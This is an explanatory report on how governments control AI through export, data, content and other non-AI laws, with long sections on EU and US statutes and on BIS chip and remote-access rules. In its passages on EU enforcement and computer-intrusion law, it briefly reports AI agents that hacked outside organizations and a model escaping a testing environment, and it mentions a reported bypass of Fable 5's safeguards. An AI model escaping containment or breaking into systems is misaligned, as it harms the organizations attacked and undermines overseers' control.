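# How governments control AI through data, cyber, telecom and export laws instead of AI statutes

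## How laws not written for AI come to bind AI systems

Governments control artificial intelligence (AI) through AI statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act, and through adjacent law. Adjacent law is legislation on trade, personal data, networks, online content and security that lawmakers wrote for other purposes and that officials now apply to AI models, the computing power behind them and their output. For example, on June 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), after a US export control letter barred foreign nationals from using them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter, which came from the Commerce Department according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026),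 relied on trade law rather than an AI statute.

### Where a state can act on an AI system

A developer needs several things to build and sell a model, and a government can interfere with each. The first is compute, the computing power that trains and runs models, which comes from specialized chips in large data centers. Export control law requires sellers to get a government license before shipping listed items abroad. It applies to chips with little reinterpretation because they are physical goods from a small number of manufacturers.

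The text and images gathered from the web to train AI contain names, faces and private details, and data protection law governs anyone who copies and uses them. Training turns the data into weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Export law covers technology as well as goods, so a regulator can treat sending weights to a foreign buyer as an export. The United States also counts releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export".

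The next stage is access for users. In countries where a company needs a license to offer a service over public networks, telecommunications law helps determine who may open a chatbot to the public. The last stage is output. Online content law can apply to the text, images and code that a model produces much as it does to material that people make. Cybersecurity law applies at every stage, since data centers, weights and user accounts all need protecting.

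The point at which a law applies affects how early and how precisely it can work. A chip rule takes effect before any particular model exists, and it distinguishes poorly between a hospital's model and a weapons laboratory's. A content rule can be far more precise, but it usually applies only after someone has made the offending material. When a company runs the model on its own servers, controlling access is the fastest option because the company can shut off the service the same day. Mistakes are hardest to correct with weights, because no later order can retrieve the copies once a developer has published them for download.

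### Three kinds of rule

"AI regulation" covers three kinds of law. An *AI statute* is a law that a legislature passed about AI. An *AI-specific rule under an older law* names AI in its text but gets its legal force from a statute on another subject. The best-known example is China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which were issued under the country's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. A *general law* never mentions AI but still applies to it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a general law that applies to AI because training a model on personal data counts as processing that data.

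An order to a single company should be classified under the law that authorizes it. If a privacy regulator orders a chatbot's owner to stop collecting children's data, a general law binds the owner, even if the order discusses only AI.

A legislature can put anything the constitution permits into an AI statute. An agency that writes an AI-specific rule must stay within the parent law, and a court can strike the rule down if it doesn't. A general law can cover AI without any new text, so it is the hardest of the three to find by searching for laws with "artificial intelligence" in the title.

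Laws in these categories also depend on one another. The AI Act requires model developers to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, so a 2019 copyright directive helps regulate AI developers. The act also makes the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a content law, determines which platforms those are.

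### From a broad statute to an order

Legislators usually write such laws broadly on purpose. They name an aim, such as national security or fair dealing with consumers, give an agency power to pursue it, and let the agency decide what the law covers. To apply such a law to AI, officials must therefore first interpret its terms, concluding for example that model weights count as "technology", or that scraping a website counts as "processing" personal data.

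Regulators often publish their interpretation of a law before acting on it. Fazlioglu reports in *How privacy and data protection laws apply to AI* that France's data protection authority, for example, treats the learning and production phases of an AI system as separate purposes, each of which the operator must define and justify. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, warned companies against quietly rewriting their privacy policies so that they can train AI on customers' data. Such guidance isn't binding, but it tells companies what the agency is likely to argue later. Fazlioglu notes that the commission's guidance foreshadowed its enforcement priorities.

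The agency can make its reading of the law binding by writing a rule, attaching conditions to a license or issuing an order. US export control uses all three. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, controls exports of civilian goods and technology that have military uses. It can amend its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to list a class of chip, and anyone exporting those chips to the countries concerned then needs a license. The rule is public and applies equally to all sellers.

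When a company applies for an export license, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can grant it on terms that the public may never see, such as limits on the customer and quantity and a requirement to report regularly on use. The applicant wants the sale, so it has reason to accept terms that BIS might struggle to impose on a whole industry.

BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a license for a named item or use and takes effect without a public rule. Similarly, Article 58 of the GDPR lets privacy regulators limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. Such orders are the fastest of these instruments and the hardest for outsiders to check.

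Courts can restrain an agency that stretches an old law too far, but their power to do so varies by law. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They had previously deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The ruling makes creative interpretation riskier for agencies such as telecommunications regulators. Export controls are harder to challenge, because Congress exempted them from the usual requirement of public notice and comment and from most ordinary judicial review.

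### What the AI statutes require

The EU AI Act places the most detailed duties on developers of frontier models. Its rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, have applied since August 2, 2025. Article 53 gives every provider four main duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used in training. A developer that releases a model openly, including its weights, is exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

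Whether a model qualifies depends mainly on its capabilities, with training compute as a stand-in. Article 51, in the European Commission's text, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and it must update the threshold when technical progress requires. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission when a model qualifies, and Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

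The heavier duties are in Article 55, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by simulated attack, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion. They can show compliance by following a code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it and Meta did not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

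In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Because the technical standards were not ready, the amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, most of them from August 2026 to December 2027. But the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, as the law firm Cooley explains, and the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on schedule on August 2, 2026.

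On paper, the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model directly (with access to source code if necessary), and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv in an interview for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

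The EU AI Act faced a harder test in the autumn, when the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. It was unclear whether the act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but Article 55 requires providers to address risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) set out four readings under which the act would cover models that a laboratory uses only internally, and tested them against the arguments for excluding such models. The Commission may now have to choose between these positions in the OpenAI and Anthropic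 cases.

California's SB 53 does not require state approval before a model is released. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and puts its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, these developers must publish a safety framework that also covers their internal use of frontier models and the security of unreleased weights, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and maintain channels for whistleblowers. They must also send that office recurring assessments of the catastrophic risk from internal use. Another firm, O'Melveny, says that each new or substantially modified model must come with a transparency report and that penalties run up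 to $1 million per violation.

California's enforcement record is thin and somewhat ambiguous. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. In late September the state attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

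The complaint Bonta then filed, dated November 15, alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). A charge of misleading the public could rest on California's AI statute, SB 53, which forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, or on the consumer protection law that the state applies to any business. The allegation alone therefore does not make the case an enforcement action under SB 53.

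New York and Illinois have also passed laws that require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, which the think tank AEI compares with California's in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Neither law has taken effect. New York's RAISE Act starts on January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also starts at the beginning of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which begin in 2028.

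South Korea's Framework Act on AI took effect on January 22, 2026. Operators must tell users when a product relies on generative AI, and developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and manage risks throughout the system's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. No frontier developer appears to have been fined under any of these five statutes so far.

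### Why governments use older laws

Laws not written for AI appeal to governments because regulators already have the power to enforce them. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the AI Office could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models for another two years. Fazlioglu found that privacy regulators applied existing law to AI much faster than legislatures passed new laws. In October 2023, the Global Privacy Assembly, an association of those regulators, resolved that current privacy law covers generative AI.

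The older laws also have staff and penalties in place. Before the AI Office gained its full powers, Agence Europe reported that only 40 of its 140 employees were working on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. By comparison, the Commission team that enforces the DSA could draw on years of experience in competition cases, and it opened proceedings against the social network X within months of gaining its powers. Maximum fines are also higher under the older laws, at 4 percent of turnover under the GDPR and 6 percent under the DSA. However, GDPR enforcement runs through 27 national systems, and Christoph notes that this fragmentation has slowed it.

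Agencies can apply existing laws to AI without waiting for a legislature to pass new ones. In April 2023, four US agencies, including the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, declared that their "existing legal authorities" apply to automated systems as they do to other practices. Five more departments joined an updated statement a year later. Both statements came without a new act of Congress. State AI statutes are of little use to a federal official who wants a model offline this week, because they belong to state governments and California's, at least, works by disclosure and fines.

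Critics answer that these laws were written for other problems. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, argues that existing privacy laws "aren't well-designed to address AI's privacy problems", as Fazlioglu quotes him. Much of privacy law relies on individuals to manage their own data, and Solove would rather have regulators analyze harms and hold developers to account. His criticism also applies to export law, which depends on who receives an item and where, while data protection law depends on whether information concerns an identifiable person. A model that could help someone build a weapon might therefore comply with both if its developer removed personal data from the training set and kept the model in the country, while a harmless chatbot might break data protection law because its sign-up page handles personal data carelessly.

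The process also drew an objection from Anthropic, which complied with the June order but said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection has merit. A company that receives a confidential letter with few reasons cannot tell what it would have to fix, and its competitors don't learn what the government will block.

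Both criticisms support writing better AI statutes more than they support leaving the older laws unused in the meantime. The EU has the most developed AI statute, but when AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, its officials first had to work out whether the statute covered a model still in testing. Laws against breaking into computers apply whether or not the software involved had reached the market, although they often require proof of a person's intent, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own.

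## US export licenses for chips and remote computing power

American companies design most of the best AI chips, so the United States can limit AI development abroad by controlling who may buy them. Since November 2026 it has also tried to control who may rent them. Its legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a trade law that covers machine tools and navigation equipment as well as processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

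### How the licensing system works

An exporter first finds the product on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and a technical description. Advanced AI chips fall under code 3A090, and the servers that contain them fall under 4A090. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. Data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall under the strictest part of 3A090. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800.

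The exporter then checks the destination. The EAR sort countries into groups, and the one that matters most for AI is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 as of January 2025, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau is outside the group, so the chip rules name it separately. To prevent a Chinese company from avoiding the rules by buying through a subsidiary in Dubai, for example, they also require a license when the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau.

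A chip can still require a license after its first sale, either for a "reexport" (a shipment from one foreign country to another) or for an "in-country transfer" (a change of user or use within a single foreign country). Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over many chips that factories outside the United States make with American technology. Without that claim, the controls would not cover most of Nvidia's output, which is made in Taiwan.

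An end-use control depends on what the buyer plans to do with an item. It can require a license for an item that could otherwise be exported to the same country without one, if the exporter has "knowledge" of the restricted use. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness that such a use is highly probable. BIS can also infer knowledge when a seller ignores or avoids the facts, so a distributor that never asks who will use 10,000 chips may still be found to have it.

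BIS reviews applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. In a case-by-case review, officials weigh each deal on its facts. Under a "presumption of denial", they start by assuming they will refuse the license, and few applicants overcome that presumption.

Under the 2018 act, shipping without a license can bring a civil fine of up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and BIS does not have to prove intent. Willful violations are crimes that carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a violator from exporting at all.

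### Chip controls from 2022 to early 2026

On October 7, 2022, BIS began to require licenses for sending the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. BIS said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced computing chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that fell outside the rule because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023, BIS rewrote the technical test to cover the H800. In December 2024, BIS tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and extended the EAR to more foreign-made items, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains.

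The Biden administration went much further in its last week. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added a control on the weights of some closed models. It favored 18 allies, including Australia and the United Kingdom, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. Countries that were neither allies nor under embargo each got a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which they could double by making commitments to the US government. A license exception let a single recipient import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, outside the quota system.

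BIS had written that the rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology alone. The chipmakers' trade association, SIA (2025), called that "simply incorrect" and said the rule imposed quotas on mainstream computing products, including consumer ones, regardless of cluster size. The association's members stood to lose sales, but its complaint about breadth was fair, because a rule meant for frontier training runs also covered buyers who would never attempt one.

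BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Companies were unsure which parts still applied because some of them had codified earlier guidance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened the controls on chip exports to China. BIS began reviewing license applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200. The change covered shipments from the United States to China that met certain conditions. The rule as printed in the Federal Register (2026) kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere, so a Shenzhen company had a better chance of getting H200s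 shipped to Shenzhen than to its subsidiary in Malaysia.

### The November 2026 rule

Until late 2026, the same Shenzhen company could avoid the licensing question by renting computing power instead of buying chips. BIS had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says that US export controls therefore did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers who could not have bought the chips.

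BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, closes much of that gap without reversing the old opinions. It treats renting computing power to certain customers as a restricted end use of the chip. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center anywhere will use them to supply a "significant" volume of compute to a company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement also covers compute supplied indirectly, such as through a reseller. BIS will review applications case by case.

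In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the text of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although BIS has to enforce it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce relied on the 2018 act to skip the usual notice and comment. Companies can still comment until January 19, 2027, but the rule already binds them.

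"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100 chips. This threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one recipient import each year under its small-order exception. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second. Chips running at 40 percent of that peak, a plausible rate for a large training run, would reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a year and California's threshold of 10^26 in about a decade. A customer who stays under the limit can therefore train a sizable model slowly but can't train frontier models at a competitive speed from one site.

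Morrison Foerster explains that the chip count covers a single data center or "linked" ones, meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators and stay below the threshold at each. The chips would be a poor substitute for one large cluster in training, where processors must constantly exchange results, but they would work well for running finished models or hundreds of small experiments.

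The license requirement also applies after delivery. If a data center later starts supplying a Chinese customer above the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license. The usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts does not apply, so a covered chip stays covered inside a foreign-made server.

Data centers that were supplying such customers before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable. The operators can point to two official opinions that renting was not an export. But they will also want more chips, so the threat to future shipments may persuade them to comply even if BIS's legal case against past rentals is weak.

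BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what customers see, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a large, ordinary business, but it is hard to enforce. A customer can use the same processors to rank products and to train a language model, and the data center's operator may be able to see little more than how busy they are. BIS expects operators to investigate who owns their customers, but that wouldn't reveal a change in workload.

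A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS cites a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there will divert chips elsewhere. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. Exporters don't need this license when the chips go to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as they file reports. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export control system.

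The rule also tightens controls on foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A Chinese firm that cannot buy an Nvidia processor might design its own and have it made in Taiwan. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had already added checks for foundries and the companies that package finished chips. These companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI processor unless its designer has approved or authorized status or they can show otherwise, for instance with a trusted packager's count of its transistors. The November rule removes some of these ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located.

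### A data center in Malaysia

Suppose a Singaporean company runs a data center in Malaysia and orders 2,000 H100s. It plans to rent all of them to the local subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, which wants to train a language model.

The seller needs a license for two reasons. The first is that Malaysia is one of the five listed destinations and the buyer is not American. The second is the end-use control, which applies because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China and 2,000 H100s come to about 31.6 million TPP, well over the 12 million limit. Renting is harder than it was but still easier than buying, because the rental gets case-by-case review, while the subsidiary would have faced a presumption of denial if it had tried to buy the chips itself.

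If an American company owned the data center instead, the exporter would not need the license for Malaysia, provided it submitted reports. The exporter would still need the end-use license, because that requirement depends on the customer and the exclusion for US companies does not cover it.

If the Shenzhen company uses the chips only to recommend products to shoppers, the recommender exemption removes the end-use license requirement. The American owner then needs no license, but the Singaporean owner still needs the one for Malaysia. If the Shenzhen company later switched to training language models, either owner would need a license for the new use.

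### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). How many chips they move is much less certain. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That median is nearly three times the quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given a middle-tier country, but the range is wide enough to support almost any view of how well the controls work.

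Prosecutors have documented far smaller amounts. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Members of the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Amounts from criminal cases are a minimum, since they include only what investigators caught and could prove.

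The largest sums come from press reports about Megaspeed, a company that bought Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* carries a headline about more than $7 billion in chip sales to China through a Megaspeed associate. The figures measure different things, and neither comes from a court finding.

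Renting chips abroad required no false labels. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data center in Jakarta. Even if each chip were rated only as high as the older H100, the cluster would exceed 36 million TPP, three times the new threshold, and Indonesia is now one of the five listed countries. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS gave no figure for the computing power that restricted users obtain this way. Without that figure, nobody outside the government can say how much computing power Chinese developers will lose under the rule.

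In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invoked a statutory power to demand information about what she called the administration's failure to enforce the chip controls (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). Faisal reports that Nvidia has since moved toward policing some of its customers and will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track processors for government audits.

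### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

Huang called the controls a failure in 2025, arguing that they had shut Nvidia out of much of its Chinese market and encouraged local rivals. Nvidia profits from selling more chips, but others have reached a similar conclusion from the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose V3 model came close to the best American models in December 2024. In its technical report, DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours.

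The example is weaker than it looks because Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, and the chip remained legal to sell to China for about a year. V3 therefore shows what a skilled lab could do with a loophole, but provides little evidence of what it could have done under a tight ban. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. He had less reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy than a chip seller or a US official.

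DeepSeek's cluster amounted to about 32 million TPP, so under the new rule a foreign data center would need a license to supply it. Without a license, a customer can rent at most about 760 of the same chips at one site. Those could complete the same training run in about five months, if slower links between them added no time. The threshold would therefore delay a lab trying to repeat the best Chinese work of 2024, but not prevent it. It would be a much greater obstacle to training runs ten or a hundred times larger.

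The controls probably make large training runs slower and more expensive for Chinese labs, and smuggling, rentals and efficient engineering have probably recovered part of the loss. The size of that part is unknown. Measuring it would require reliable counts of the chips that Chinese labs use inside and outside China, and some idea of what they would have built without the controls.

American sellers' losses are easier to see, although the controls are not the only cause. According to Faisal, Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling licensed H200s, but it still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

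### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill before Congress would give BIS direct power over remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would amend the 2018 act to let BIS regulate a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would cover reckless and negligent access as well as deliberate access, but leave the standard of proof for crimes unchanged. The secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules but would not need their approval.

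This power would reach further than the November rule, which applies only when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad. An American data center that buys its processors from an American seller exports nothing, so a Shenzhen company can apparently still rent those processors in Virginia. The bill would let BIS restrict that rental. It would also give the agency a firmer answer to operators who cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

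The bill has not become law. It went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. A companion bill from Senator David McCormick, dated December 2025 in wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*, went to the same committee.

Its best chance now is the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. On December 3 the committee's chair, Tim Scott, backed adding a group of chip measures to it, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal says that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and that the package includes language, backed by McCormick, on Chinese firms' remote use of chips in overseas data centers. That language may be narrower than the House bill, so passing it might not give BIS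 power over rentals inside the United States.

The sponsor's office said in July that the AI OVERWATCH Act, part of the same package, would write into law for 18 months the administration's ban on shipping the most advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern" (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). BIS could not then lift the ban on its own, the way it relaxed its policy on H200s in January. Faisal adds that Congress would get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.

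Another measure in the package, the Chip Security Act, aims to curb smuggling by requiring exported chips to carry or undergo some form of security check. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in the version that a House committee approved in March. Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and it could use "periodic" inspections, which need not be a surprise. A smuggler who knows when an inspection is coming can borrow or return enough chips to pass it. Checking a chip's location remotely would be harder to prepare for, but the bill leaves the choice of method to Commerce.

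## US export law applied to AI models

Export law is harder to apply to a finished model than to a chip, because the model is a file that most customers never receive. They send questions to the developer's servers and get answers back. The US government has still tried twice to bring models under export law. In January 2025 it put the weights of some models on the control list, and in June 2026 it barred foreigners from using two models made by Anthropic.

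### The first control on weights

The Diffusion Rule, best known for its chip quotas, also created control-list entry 4E091. According to Perkins Coie, the entry covered the weights of any closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. California later used the same threshold in SB 53. Exporters needed a license to send such weights to any country, including allies, although King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes that the rule also created a license exception for these weights alone. BIS used training compute because it considered compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. Compute is also practical to use because a developer can calculate it from its own records before anyone has tested the model.

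The entry did not cover models whose weights anyone can download, however much compute went into them. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that this left most open-source AI development outside the controls. The exemption followed from the general principle that the EAR do not apply to technology or software that its owner has published. This had the odd result that a company needed permission to share private weights with one customer in Brazil, but not to publish them for anyone to download, including Chinese military laboratories.

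Entry 4E091, the control on closed weights, never had much effect. BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so by June 2026 the entry remained in the regulations but was not enforced. Even if enforced, it would have been of little use against Anthropic, because customers used the company's models without the weights leaving its servers.

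### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defense.

A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to show their most advanced models to the government before release. The order allowed up to 30 days for the review and stated that it created no mandatory licensing, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

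Soon after the release, officials learned that researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS had often sent such letters to chip companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the letters usually concern sales to particular customers and often come before a broader public rule. Lutnick's letter, however, did not name a customer or country.

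Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models, including deemed exports. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he gave no reason for the restrictions and threatened civil and criminal penalties, citing a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or withdrawing it, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

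The license requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those on Anthropic's staff. Export law does not count US citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign, so an engineer with a green card could keep working on the models, but one on a temporary work visa could not.

HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

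The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was and what happened before the letter. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports former White House AI czar David Sacks's claim that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the flaw. According to Sacks, the administration then asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He called export controls a reluctant last resort against a company that he said had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, cites a senior official who also blamed the company's response to the government's concerns.

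Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. In its view, the report described nothing that other public models could not do. The company argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, frontier developers would have to stop releasing new models. It did not mention a request to withdraw Fable 5 in this statement or in the one it published on June 30.

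The public evidence on the severity of the flaw favors Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, and R Street, a free-market think tank, quotes a security researcher who had read the findings and thought the order would hurt national defense. The government has not published its own evidence, which may be stronger, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request.

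Politics made the export order look worse. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck down that designation in August. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. His reaction is some reason to suspect a grudge against Anthropic, but it does not show that the Commerce Department shared it.

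### How the order ended

On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Meanwhile, senior Anthropic executives were negotiating with Commerce. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background to reduce friction.

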